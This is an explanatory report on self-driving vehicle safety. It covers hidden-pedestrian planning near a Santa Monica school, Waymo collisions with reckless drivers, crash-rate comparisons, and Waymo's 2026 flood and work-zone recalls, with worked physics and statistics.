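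However, 15.9 mph would have been slow enough only because of where the car was when she appeared. From two metres closer, a car travelling at that speed would have hit her at about 12 mph. A planner can't predict where a child will step out, so it has to choose a speed that is low enough for every position along the queue.

### Planning for someone who may not be there

An occlusion-aware planner treats hidden space as possibly occupied. It repeats four steps several times a second.

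1. It marks the unseen area. The software traces lines from the sensors to the edges of each obstacle, and whatever lies behind is unknown. On 24th Street, that would have included most of the gaps between the queuing cars.
2. It places a possible pedestrian at the edge of that area, at the point nearest to the car's path. This person has no sensor data behind them.
3. It computes everywhere the person could reach over the next few seconds, given an assumed top speed. For someone who can run at u metres per second in any direction, that is a circle whose radius grows by u metres every second.
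4. It chooses a speed from which the car can still stop before it enters the space the person could have reached.

Suppose the hidden edge is g metres to the side of the car's path. A pedestrian moving at u reaches the path after T = g/u seconds. When they step out, the car can avoid hitting them with its front if it is far enough away to stop, which takes vt + v²/2a metres, or so close that it has already gone by when they arrive, which means within vT metres. Between those two distances it can do neither. To make sure that no such positions exist, the stopping distance has to be no longer than vT, which gives

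v ≤ 2a(T − t)

With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the highest safe speeds are:

| Sideways gap to the hidden edge | Pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s | Pedestrian runs at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 5 mph | None |
| 2 m | 26 mph | 5 mph |
| 3 m | 47 mph | 16 mph |

This simplified version assumes that the car sees nothing until the person leaves the edge, and it does not count a pedestrian who runs into the car's side. It still shows that small changes can greatly affect the safe speed. With a two-metre gap between the car and the queue and a 0.5-second delay, the safe speed for a running child is 5 mph. Widening the gap by one metre raises it to 16 mph. Cutting the delay to 0.25 seconds instead raises it to 13 mph, so a faster computer does let a vehicle drive somewhat faster safely. When the gap is only one metre, a running child reaches the car's path before the brakes take effect,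 and slowing down can only make the impact less severe.

### Set-based prediction

Ordinary prediction estimates each road user's most likely path, and perhaps a few alternatives. Set-based prediction computes every position a road user could reach within assumed limits on speed and acceleration. If the car's planned path never overlaps those positions while the car is moving, the two can collide only if someone exceeds those limits. This guarantee is much firmer than a probability, and it also covers people the sensors have never detected.

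The sets of possible positions grow quickly. A child who can run at 3 m/s could be anywhere within 9 metres after three seconds, which covers the whole width of a residential street. Planners therefore check only as far ahead as the car needs to make an emergency stop. From 17 mph the car stops in about 1.6 seconds, in which time the child could run less than 5 metres. The planner always keeps one checked emergency stop in reserve. It drives on only while it can find a new one, and otherwise carries out the last one it checked.

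Remembering what the sensors showed earlier shrinks the sets further. If they showed an empty gap between two cars half a second ago, anyone there now must have come from a hidden area next to it and can't have got far. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, the study of hill crests described earlier, also tracks unseen road users over time. A hidden stretch of road is easier to handle than a school queue, though, because cars mostly appear in lanes, while a child can come out of any gap.

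### What it is reasonable to assume

All of these methods require someone to choose an assumed top speed for the hidden person. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, makes this choice explicit. Its mathematical rules are meant to keep a vehicle out of situations where a collision is unavoidable, provided that other road users behave within "reasonable" limits. Scanlon and colleagues classify RSS as a model of conflict avoidance, the part of driving that NIEON leaves out.

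The best-known rule gives the minimum gap to a vehicle ahead:

d = vt + ½ct² + (v + ct)²/2b − w²/2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w that of the car in front. The formula assumes that the car behind accelerates at c during its reaction time t and then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes no harder than B. For two cars at 120 km/h, with t = 0.5 s, c = 2 m/s², b = 7 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap is 32 metres. The last term reflects the reasonable assumption that friction limits how hard the car in front can brake. If that car could stop instantly, the term would disappear and the gap would be 101 metres, or 69 metres longer.

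RSS also requires caution where the view is limited, but the assumptions for those situations are much harder to agree on. If the top speed of a hidden pedestrian is assumed to be 1.5 m/s, a car passing two metres from the queue may do 26 mph, and the Waymo's approach was well below that limit. Raising the assumed speed to 3 m/s lowers the limit to 5 mph, which the Waymo exceeded more than threefold. The formula doesn't determine which assumption is reasonable. Walking pace may be a sensible assumption on an ordinary street in the middle of the night, but a running child is about the most foreseeable hazard outside a school at 8:30 in the morning, with a crossing guard on duty. The Waymo had also dropped off a passenger at the school moments before.

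### Learning where people are likely to be

A planner can instead estimate the likelihood that somebody is there. Some of the evidence comes from the place and time, since recorded drives show where pedestrians tend to emerge. The rest comes from other road users, who may see what the vehicle can't. If an oncoming driver brakes for no visible reason, there may be a person in front of their car.

Take some invented numbers. Suppose one gap in a thousand has a child about to step out, and a nearby driver brakes suddenly in 90% of those cases but in only 2% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a child after the driver brakes is

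0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4%

That is more than 40 times the original estimate and surely enough to justify slowing down, although in 24 of every 25 such slowdowns nobody would be there.

Learned estimates let a vehicle be more cautious only where it needs to be, but they give no guarantee. They are also hard to test, because children who run out from behind cars are rare in recorded driving, and the recordings often don't show whether anyone was in the hidden area. An estimate that is right on average can still be useless in a particular case. In Santa Monica, the girl's car was already standing in a queue, so there was no braking from which to infer that she might be there. Using learned estimates to slow down more than the fixed assumptions require seems safer than using them to justify going faster.

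### Would cautious cars bring traffic to a halt?

A car that planned for a sprinting child behind every parked car would have to drive very slowly on most city streets, and in the one-metre case in the table it could not move at all. A five-kilometre trip takes about 7.5 minutes at a steady 25 mph and nearly 19 at 10 mph. Few people would ride in such a slow car, and other drivers would overtake it, perhaps where overtaking is more dangerous. This is a serious objection to using worst-case planning on every street.

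It is much weaker near a school. Driving at 10 mph instead of 17 adds about 9 seconds over 100 metres. The vehicle can use a map and a clock to tell when it is near a school at drop-off time, and a driverless taxi company can also route its cars down another street, as Koopman suggests.

A planner can also be designed to limit the harm from a collision rather than guarantee a stop. It might allow a small chance of a 5 mph impact but not of a 20 mph one, so the car could still drive slowly where the gap is only a metre. By that standard, the Waymo's approach looks fairly good for the child who appeared, but rather worse for one who might have run out when the car was two metres closer. Somebody has to decide how much risk of an impact at each speed is acceptable next to a school. NHTSA's investigation may produce the first official view on this, since the agency is examining how Waymo intended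 the car to behave as well as what happened.

### Borrowing another vehicle's view

The girl was hidden from the Waymo, but she walked in front of one vehicle and behind another, and a camera at the school recorded the queue. In shared perception, also called cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside units send each other what their sensors detect, so that one can supply what another's sensors can't detect.

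By the dry-road values, the Waymo could have stopped in time with 0.07 seconds more warning, because it needed only about another half a metre at 17 mph. A roadside unit that reported the girl when she got out of the car would have given it far more warning than that, even allowing a tenth of a second for the message to arrive.

In *Class-Adaptive Cooperative Perception*, Agyei Kyem, Asamoah and Aboah (2026) explain that vehicles can share raw sensor data, lists of detected objects, or intermediate features, which are the numbers a perception model computes while turning raw data into such a list. Raw data preserves the most detail but is bulky. A lidar scan of 100,000 points, with four numbers per point, takes up about 1.6 megabytes, so sending ten scans a second requires about 128 megabits per second. A list of 50 objects needs well under one megabit per second, but it leaves out anything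 the sender failed to recognise. Sharing intermediate features has performed well in tests, and most recent research uses this method.

The researchers found that most such systems combine data in the same way for every type of object, which suits cars better than people. A pedestrian covers about 0.6 by 0.6 metres, which typical models compress into roughly a single grid cell. The researchers' model processes small and large objects separately and gives rarer types more weight in training. On V2X-Real, a set of real recordings from vehicles and roadside units, it had a higher average score than strong earlier methods in every combination of vehicles and roadside units they tested. Scores improved most for trucks and clearly for pedestrians, but were about the same for cars. The comparison was with other ways of sharing data, so it doesn't show how much sharing adds to what a single vehicle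 can detect. The scores also don't measure how many hidden pedestrians a system detects early enough for a car to stop.

Sharing also requires the sender and receiver to place objects in the same positions. If the sender's estimate of its own heading is off by one degree, the reported position of a pedestrian 50 metres away is wrong by almost 90 centimetres, more than the pedestrian's width. Near a row of queuing cars, that error can place a child who is on the pavement side of a car in the middle of the road, or the reverse. The receiver also has to guard against faulty or malicious messages, because a false report of a child can make it brake hard in traffic.

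The largest obstacle is probably that few vehicles take part. Two vehicles in the queue, the girl's own and the Suburban, were well placed to detect her in the gap. If one vehicle in ten could share its sensor data, the chance that at least one of those two could do so would be 19%. If one in two could, the chance would be 75%. A fixed unit at the school would not depend on which vehicles were in the queue, and a city could install such units first on the streets where children cross every morning.

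Even a perfect shared view would only have put the girl on the Waymo's list of objects a few seconds sooner. She would have been standing on the far side of a stopped car, on a street full of children doing the same, and the software would still have had to predict that this child might run.

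## Speeding and wrong-way drivers: collisions with Waymo vehicles

A speeding or wrong-way driver is often in full view for several seconds, much longer than the girl in Santa Monica was. A self-driving vehicle can still collide with one, either because its software does not predict such driving or because the vehicle has no room to get out of the way. Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but according to the company's own figures, the reduction is much smaller for rear-end and head-on crashes than for most other types.

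### The crash reports

Operators describe each crash to NHTSA in their own words, so the main accounts of the crashes below come from Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that such narratives can obscure which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one. A language model that read only the narratives recognised this in seven of them, even though it was told to judge only by the points of contact. Some narratives also omit facts recorded elsewhere in the same filing, such as an airbag deployment.

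The earliest of the four crashes happened just before 1 a.m. on May 13, 2024, on the 10 Freeway in Los Angeles. A Waymo with a test driver aboard was travelling at 34 mph behind a box truck when a car approaching from behind hit its rear left corner, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7681* (2024), a copy of the filing. Waymo estimated the other car's speed at about 86 mph in a 65 mph zone, according to The Machine Record, a public register of incidents involving commercial robots. The car was therefore gaining on the Waymo at about 52 mph, or 23 m/s. If nothing had blocked its view, a rear-facing sensor with a range of 200 metres would have had the car in view for more than 8 seconds before the crash.

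The truck kept the Waymo from speeding up, and braking would have made the impact worse, which left moving to the right. If a vehicle accelerates sideways at a for half the manoeuvre and slows its sideways movement at the same rate for the other half, moving y metres takes

t = 2√(y/a)

With a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², a car needs 2.7 seconds to move over a full lane of 3.6 metres and one second to move half a metre. The vehicles touched only at the corners, and the other driver had already moved partly into the lane to the left, so moving half a metre might have prevented the collision. But the software would have had to predict that this driver would not change lanes in time, even though drivers who come up fast nearly always do. The filing does not mention any reaction before the impact.

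The Waymo's low speed also increased the closing speed. If it had been traveling at 65 mph, the gap would have closed at 21 mph, and both vehicles would have had more than twice as long to react. The filing gives no reason for the truck's low speed, and the highway patrol could not say at the time which vehicle was at fault.

In June 2026, a driverless Waymo was stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, at 2:53 a.m., in the right-hand of two left-turn lanes. An SUV approached from behind at high speed, crossed two lanes to the left into the Waymo's lane, then veered right and hit the Waymo's rear right side. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15547* (2026) reproduces both the narrative and the data fields for the crash. Only the data fields record that the SUV's airbags deployed and that both vehicles needed towing. The narrative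 wrongly places Scottsdale in California.

A car accelerating from a standstill at 3 m/s² takes about 1.8 seconds to travel its own length. An SUV at 60 mph would cover 48 metres in that time. The Waymo could perhaps have pulled forward, but it would have had to enter the intersection on red and start moving before it was clear which lane the SUV would end up in. If the Waymo had dodged right, it would have moved into the SUV's final path.

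Early on July 26, 2026, a car hit a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles, crossed the double yellow lines and struck the front left of an oncoming Waymo. According to Waymo's filing, as summarised in The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, the pedestrian was seriously injured and both of the Waymo's riders reported injuries. The summary doesn't include the Waymo's speed or how it responded. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Pico Union*, Waymo said the pedestrian was pushing a cart across the street.

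The pedestrian may have been the only early sign of danger. A planner that predicted a collision between two other road users could have slowed the vehicle beforehand, since a driver about to collide may swerve. Once the swerve began, there was very little time to react, because a car traveling at 30 mph and at an angle of 15 degrees to the lane moves a full lane sideways in about one second.

The Los Angeles crash of September 2026 was closer to a wrong-way collision. At 10:07 p.m., an oncoming SUV entered an intersection at high speed, cut across three lanes and continued towards a Waymo against the direction of traffic. The Waymo "began to slow to yield to the SUV", according to the filing, which The Machine Record reproduces. The vehicles collided front to front, and the SUV pushed the Waymo backwards into a streetlight. The SUV's driver went to hospital with "alleged serious injuries",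 according to the filing.

Waymo's narrative gives no speeds or distances. If the SUV was travelling at 45 mph at an angle of 30 degrees, it crossed the three lanes in about 1.1 seconds. A Waymo that started braking at 7 m/s² after a quarter of a second would have slowed by about 13 mph in that time. This would have reduced the force of the impact, but the SUV would still have hit a stationary car in its path. The Waymo was in the right-hand lane, with the kerb on one side and the SUV approaching from the other.

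In an earlier crash, Waymo's software and test driver had even less room to avoid the collision. On December 20, 2024, a Waymo with a test driver was first in line at a red light on Bundy Drive in Los Angeles, with an SUV to its left and a pickup to its right. According to Waymo's report to California's vehicle regulator, another SUV approached in an oncoming lane, ran the light, hit a car, narrowly missed a pedestrian and then struck the Waymo. The test driver took over just before the impact.

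### Who hits whom

NHTSA's *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) covers 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. In rear-end crashes involving automated vehicles without a safety driver, the automated vehicle was struck in 256 and struck another vehicle in six. Head-on crashes made up about 1% of crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, but they tend to be serious. Using a smaller set of reports, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged in *Rise of the machines* that a reasonable person would or might have reported five of six head-on crashes to the police, compared with about a fifth of all crashes.

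Abrupt braking can contribute to a rear-end crash, even though the driver behind usually gets the blame. In Wiacek's data, 78% of the driverless vehicles hit from behind were standing still, 13% were moving slowly at a steady speed and 9% were slowing down. Most were waiting at red lights or stop signs or in traffic, so abrupt braking is probably a minor cause. It can't be ruled out, because a car that has just braked hard to a stop also counts as standing still.

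### Several futures for each driver

Prediction software usually calculates several possible paths for each road user and gives each path a probability. In Waymo's public prediction benchmark, for example, models receive about one second of past movement and predict up to six paths over the next eight seconds. The planner then searches for a path for the vehicle that works reasonably well against all the predicted paths, giving more weight to the likely ones.

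For a car approaching a red light, the model might assign a 90% probability to stopping, 9% to turning right and 1% to a few other paths combined. Training compares these probabilities with what the driver did. A common penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the path the driver took. Over many examples, the average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match how often each path occurs in the recordings.

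Prediction models give little weight to reckless behaviour for this reason. If 20 drivers in a million go through the red light at high speed, the correct probability is 0.002%, and a model that predicts only six paths can leave this one out and still be right in 99.998% of cases. Developers could train the model on the reckless examples a thousand times as often, but it might then give ordinary drivers a 2% chance of running the light. At a junction where 50 cars approach in a few minutes, that would cause one needless alarm on average. This is another form of the base-rate problem described earlier.

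An approaching driver's speed and distance from the stop line give a better estimate of whether they will run a red light than other drivers' usual behaviour does. To stop at the line, a car must decelerate at v²/2s, where v is its speed and s is the distance left. At 60 mph, this is 3.6 m/s² from 100 metres away, which is hard braking but quite possible. It rises to 7.2 m/s² at 50 metres and 9 m/s² at 40 metres, about the most that dry tyres can provide. By then the driver is almost certain to run the light, but the car will reach the line in only 1.5 seconds.

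All of this requires a continuous track of the other vehicle, which the Uber software in Tempe lost each time it changed an object's label. Some warning signs also need a longer track than others. The model can measure speed in a fraction of a second, but if it considers only the last second, a driver who weaves from one side of the lane to the other every five seconds seems to be drifting slightly.

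Tests of rare situations can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in ordinary driving. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. Autoware demonstrated 6 of 14 behavioural competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of the average human driver. They also found previously unknown unsafe situations. Waymo's cars don't use Autoware, and the crash rate covers all the situations in the test, so it doesn't show how much aggressive drivers contributed.

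### Crash warnings from dashcam video

Another type of model tries to predict a crash directly from dashcam video. It gives every frame a risk score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers measure the warning time from the first alarm to the impact. Warning time means little without a false-alarm rate, because a useless model that raised the alarm in the first frame of every video would get the longest possible warning time.

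In a 2025 contest, the dashcam company Nexar asked entrants to judge clips that ended 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds before a collision or near-collision. With 1.5 seconds of warning, a car has time to brake hard but not to complete the 2.7-second lane change described above. A forward-facing camera would not have helped on the 10 Freeway or in Scottsdale, where the other vehicle came from behind.

Test sets contain far more crashes than ordinary driving does. Waymo cites a national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, or one per 300,000 miles. At an average of 30 mph, that is one every 10,000 hours. A model that raised one false alarm an hour would therefore raise about 10,000 for every real crash. LSRE would need to improve greatly, since in the simulated test described earlier it flagged danger in about 1% of uneventful driving even after filtering. Such a model could still be useful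 if an alarm made the car leave a slightly larger gap instead of braking hard.

### Noticing an erratic driver and getting out of the way

Suppose a wrong-way driver and a self-driving car approach each other in the same motorway lane, each at 29 m/s (65 mph). They are closing at 58 m/s, so a gap of 250 metres lasts

250 / (29 + 29) ≈ 4.3 seconds

If the self-driving car recognises the danger at 250 metres and the next lane is free, it can respond in half a second, change lanes in 2.7 seconds and have about 1.1 seconds to spare. If it doesn't recognise that the other car is in its lane until they are 100 metres apart, perhaps because the road curves, it has 1.7 seconds before they collide and can't complete the lane change.

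If the car only brakes, it has room to stop but can still be hit. With the same half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², it stops after 75 metres and 4.6 seconds. The other car is then about 41 metres away and arrives 1.4 seconds later. Braking halves the closing speed at impact and delays the impact by 1.7 seconds, during which the other driver might react. A car that can stop within its sight distance can therefore avoid hitting a stalled truck, but an oncoming vehicle may still hit it.

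Early detection is most valuable when it keeps the car from getting boxed in. A planner that detects a speeding or weaving driver 8 seconds away can drop back from the truck ahead, avoid driving alongside another vehicle or move into the next lane while it is still empty. At a red light, it can stop a few metres short of the car in front to leave room to pull out. These precautions cause little disruption even if the driver turns out to be harmless, so the threshold for taking them can be much lower than for emergency braking.

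In May 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov posted a video in which a car hits a wall on the 10 Freeway and stops in front of a driverless Waymo, which steers around it. ABC7's *Waymo driverless car avoids crash on 10 Freeway in LA, video shows* (2026) reports that Dolgov blamed street racing and said the Waymo had detected the situation early. The Waymo had space to pass, unlike the one on Bundy Drive. Because Waymo chose which video to publish, the video shows that the system can avoid such a crash but not how often it does.

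### Fatal crashes in simulation

In the simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, described earlier, Waymo's software replaced one of the human drivers. In some runs it replaced the initiator, who had started the conflict, for example by speeding or running a red light. In others it replaced the responder, who had to react to the initiator's mistake. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash as the initiator and 82% as the responder.

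The 100% result is easier to achieve because a car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights removes the cause of such a crash without needing quick reflexes. As the responder, the software still faces the same reckless driver as the person it replaced. It failed to avoid seven crashes in that role, but made the impact less severe in four of them. In the other three, another vehicle hit it from behind, as also happened in Scottsdale and on the 10 Freeway.

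The simulations cover one Arizona suburb, so they don't show how Waymo's cars would perform everywhere. Waymo carried out both the reconstructions and the simulations.

### The fleet-wide comparison

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. It has not yet driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

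Waymo counts the crashes it has reported to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. It calculates crash rates for human drivers from police crash records and official mileage for the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

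Waymo's breakdown by crash type is more useful for judging how well its cars cope with other people's driving. The table compares the number of crashes Waymo had with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance.

| Crash type | Airbag crashes, humans | Airbag crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, humans | Injury crashes, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 241 | 12 | 404 | 15 |
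| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 | 72 | 2 |
| Front-to-rear | 57 | 34 | 169 | 88 |
| Head-on | 13 | 9 | – | – |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 30 | 19 | 55 | 23 |

Single-vehicle crashes have almost disappeared, and intersection crashes have fallen by about 95%. Front-to-rear crashes have fallen by less than half and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. For head-on and secondary crashes with an airbag deployment, the difference from human drivers is not statistically significant. The Venice Boulevard crash would probably count as a secondary crash. Good driving can prevent nearly all crashes with walls or parked cars, but a driver has much less control over being hit from behind.

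Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) provide the main independent check. They read crash narratives from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, a figure that is based on 13 crashes and could be due to chance. The overall reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 3% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

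The researchers made their own judgments, but both the narratives and the mileage came from Waymo. They also note that the human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, such as those who may have hit the Waymos described above. Doing better than that average does not in itself make a vehicle safe. Waymo replies that the average is the right comparison for measuring its cars' current effect on the road.

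About half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, which also lowers the injury figures because there were fewer people to hurt. Jang compared the more serious crashes of several operators with those of human drivers and found that empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the difference in how often someone was injured. Empty vehicles can't explain all of Waymo's advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments have fallen too, by 82%.

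The time of day probably biases the comparison against Waymo. All four main crashes above happened late at night or early in the morning, when crash rates are generally higher. Waymo can't adjust for this because the official mileage figures are annual averages. In the IIHS sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests Waymo's cars may do more of their driving at night.

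Neither comparison covers freeways. IIHS excluded them because driverless Waymos did not use them during the period it studied. Waymo still excludes them because it considers its freeway mileage too limited for a statistical comparison, and it does not report what share of its driving is on freeways. Of the four main crashes, only the one in Scottsdale could be in Waymo's figures. The Venice Boulevard and September crashes happened after the cut-off date, and the 10 Freeway crash happened on a freeway with a test driver aboard.

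## Flooded roads and freeway work zones: the Waymo recalls of 2026

Flooded roads and closed lanes stay in place, so a self-driving vehicle can stop before reaching one if it recognises the hazard in time. In 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to stop. One detected floodwater in San Antonio, slowed down and drove in anyway. Others drove into closed freeway work zones at least 16 times between April and November. The last three of these incidents happened more than four months after Waymo had finished installing a fix.

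### An empty car in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo wrote in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA, that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water then swept the car into a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

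Waymo restricted its service the same day and decided on a recall four days later. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving systems. Waymo defined the defect as limited to higher-speed roads, where a car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable.

Waymo owns all the cars and could change their instructions remotely, so none had to go back to a workshop. As an interim remedy, it shrank the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. Nothing in the form indicates that the remedy changed how a car responds to water.

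On May 11, the regulator, NHTSA, told Waymo by letter that its report lacked a final remedy and that it had to file an amended report (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). Waymo was still working on software updates for flooded roads later that month, and it does not appear to have published a final remedy since. It also left blank the form's field for the cause of the defect.

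The form doesn't record how far away the car was when it detected the water or how fast it drove in. On a wet road, with a half-second reaction and braking at 4 m/s², a car at 40 mph needs about 49 metres to stop, including 40 metres of braking. A car that has braked to half its speed has used three-quarters of its braking distance. If the San Antonio car slowed from 40 to 20 mph, another 10 metres of braking at the same rate would have stopped it.

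### Why water is hard to judge

Dry asphalt is rough enough to scatter a laser beam in all directions, so some of the light returns to the lidar. Calm water reflects more like a mirror. If the lidar is two metres above the road, its beam meets the surface 50 metres ahead at an angle of 2.3 degrees, and about 78% of the light bounces forward, away from the car. At 10 metres, the angle is about 11 degrees and about 30% of the light bounces forward. The rest enters the water, which absorbs infrared light. At 1,550 nanometres, a common wavelength in long-range lidars, a few millimetres of water absorb nearly all the light that enters.

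The lidar's point cloud therefore often has a gap where the road should be. A harmless wet patch or very dark asphalt can leave a similar gap. Sometimes the reflected beam hits a car or wall beyond the water and returns by the same route. The lidar calculates positions as if the beam had travelled in a straight line, so it places the car or wall below the road.

In a camera image, a flat sheet of water reflects the sky or the buildings behind it, and muddy water under a grey sky can look much like asphalt. Radar waves also bounce forward off a smooth water surface, away from the sensor.

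Even a vehicle that is certain about the water still needs to know how deep it is, and a few centimetres can matter a great deal. Take a car of 2,200 kg that is 4.7 metres long and 1.9 wide, with its underside 15 centimetres above the road, and treat it as a sealed box. Every centimetre of water above the underside lifts about 89 kg off the tyres. A current flowing across the road also pushes the car sideways with a force of

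F = ½ρCAu²

where ρ is the density of water, C is a drag coefficient (1.1 here), A is the submerged area of the car's side and u is the speed of the current. The table assumes a current of 2 m/s and a friction coefficient of 0.5.

| Water depth | Weight left on the tyres | Maximum grip | Sideways push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 1,750 kg | 8,600 N | 500 N |
| 30 cm | 860 kg | 4,200 N | 1,600 N |
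| 35 cm | 410 kg | 2,000 N | 2,100 N |
| 40 cm | None, the car floats | 0 N | 2,600 N |

In this example, the car easily stays in place in 30 centimetres of water but slides at 35. The exact depths will differ for real cars, which let water in and aren't box-shaped.

A vehicle with a detailed map can estimate the depth of floodwater without seeing the bottom. The map gives the normal height of the road surface and the sensors locate the water's edge, so the depth at any point is how far the road there lies below the road at the edge. On a 3% slope, the water is 30 centimetres deep 10 metres from the edge. If the software misplaces the edge by two metres, its estimate is off by 6 centimetres, which is more than the difference in the table between the depth at which a vehicle holds and the depth at which it slides. The method also assumes the road is still there under the water, and floods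 can wash it away.

Other traffic can provide a better measurement of the water's depth. If a car ahead drives through with the water halfway up its wheels, the depth in that lane is fairly clear.

### When slowing down is not enough

Most obstacles leave free space beside them that the planner can steer through. If the software has not yet identified an object, slowing down gives it more time to do so. But floodwater may cover the whole road, and getting closer reveals little about its depth. The vehicle may have to stop or turn back while the depth is still uncertain.

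Suppose the water is impassable with probability p. A needless stop costs S, and driving into impassable water costs E. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)S and driving on has an expected cost of pE, so stopping is better when

p > S / (S + E)

If driving into impassable water is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is impassable is above about 1%.

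Slowing down does little to reduce E, since the car still ends up in the water. It makes sense for a shallow puddle, where the main danger is that the tyres lose contact with the road at speed. The San Antonio car slowed as if for a puddle, although its software had already flagged the water as possibly impassable.

One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road is risky, because the driver behind may not expect it. That raises S and would explain why Waymo's description of the defect mentions only higher-speed roads. This is a guess, given the blank field in the form. A car can reduce the risk by braking early and gently, but at 2 m/s² it needs 89 metres to stop from 40 mph, so it has to recognise the water from further away.

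A low threshold for stopping also causes false alarms, the trade-off that led Uber to delay braking before the Tempe crash. In early May, a Waymo stalled at water on North Lamar Boulevard in Austin while human drivers in the next lane got through without difficulty, according to witnesses cited by Traffic Technology Today.

### Three times in the water in Atlanta

On May 20, a month after the San Antonio incident, more than two inches (5 cm) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. Waymo said that only one of its vehicles there needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were temporarily held up. Footage showed one car standing in water almost up to its headlights, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

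Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was riding in a Waymo that afternoon and told the newspaper that it got stuck three times. It first tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park, where a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road near Morehouse College at normal speed, stopped for 5 to 10 minutes and then got out by itself. Finally, it got stuck under a bridge, and an agent had to reverse it again. A car with a human driver then picked her up. Her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours.

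Her account suggests a wider problem than the one in the recall. The San Antonio car detected the water and slowed, but if her car entered the second flood at normal speed, its software either missed the water or judged it harmless. She was a passenger and may have misjudged the speed, and Waymo has not published the car's data.

She said traffic in the left lane under the bridge was getting through easily, but the Waymo took the right lane, where the water was deeper. The planner either had no way to use the other cars' progress as evidence of which lane was passable or gave it too little weight. The church car park exposed a different weakness. Pulling over is a standard response when an automated driving system is in difficulty, but it works only if the software can tell that the chosen spot is dry.

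By May 21, Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and its San Antonio service had been suspended since April. Semafor reported pauses in six cities but named only Atlanta. Service in Atlanta resumed after a week, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that it had resumed in the other paused cities too.

### Weather alerts and map closures

Waymo told the newspaper that its flood precautions were in place that day, but that Atlanta flooded before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory. The company called such alerts "just one of the inputs" to its weather monitoring, but the monitoring did not keep the cars out of the water.

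An underpass can flood quickly even when its drains remove most of the rain. Five centimetres of rain on one hectare of paved ground is 500 cubic metres of water. If the drains carry away 80% and the rest collects in a dip 20 metres long and 15 wide, the water there is roughly 33 centimetres deep, nearly enough to make the car in the table slide. A forecaster can warn that heavy rain is coming to a city but can't usually say which dip will fill or which drain is blocked, so until an alert arrives, a car already on the road has only its own sensors to detect the flooding.

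A burst water main can flood a road in any weather. The newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to such a flood, and Waymo did not answer.

Map closures are more precise. If Waymo knows that an underpass floods, it can remove that road from the map before a storm, so the car never has to assess the water. This works well for known low points, but somebody has to list them in advance. The interim remedy applied only to higher-speed roads, so it may not have covered the streets where Knudsen's car got stuck. An operator can also close a road for the whole fleet as soon as one car reports water there, but the first car has to recognise the water on its own.

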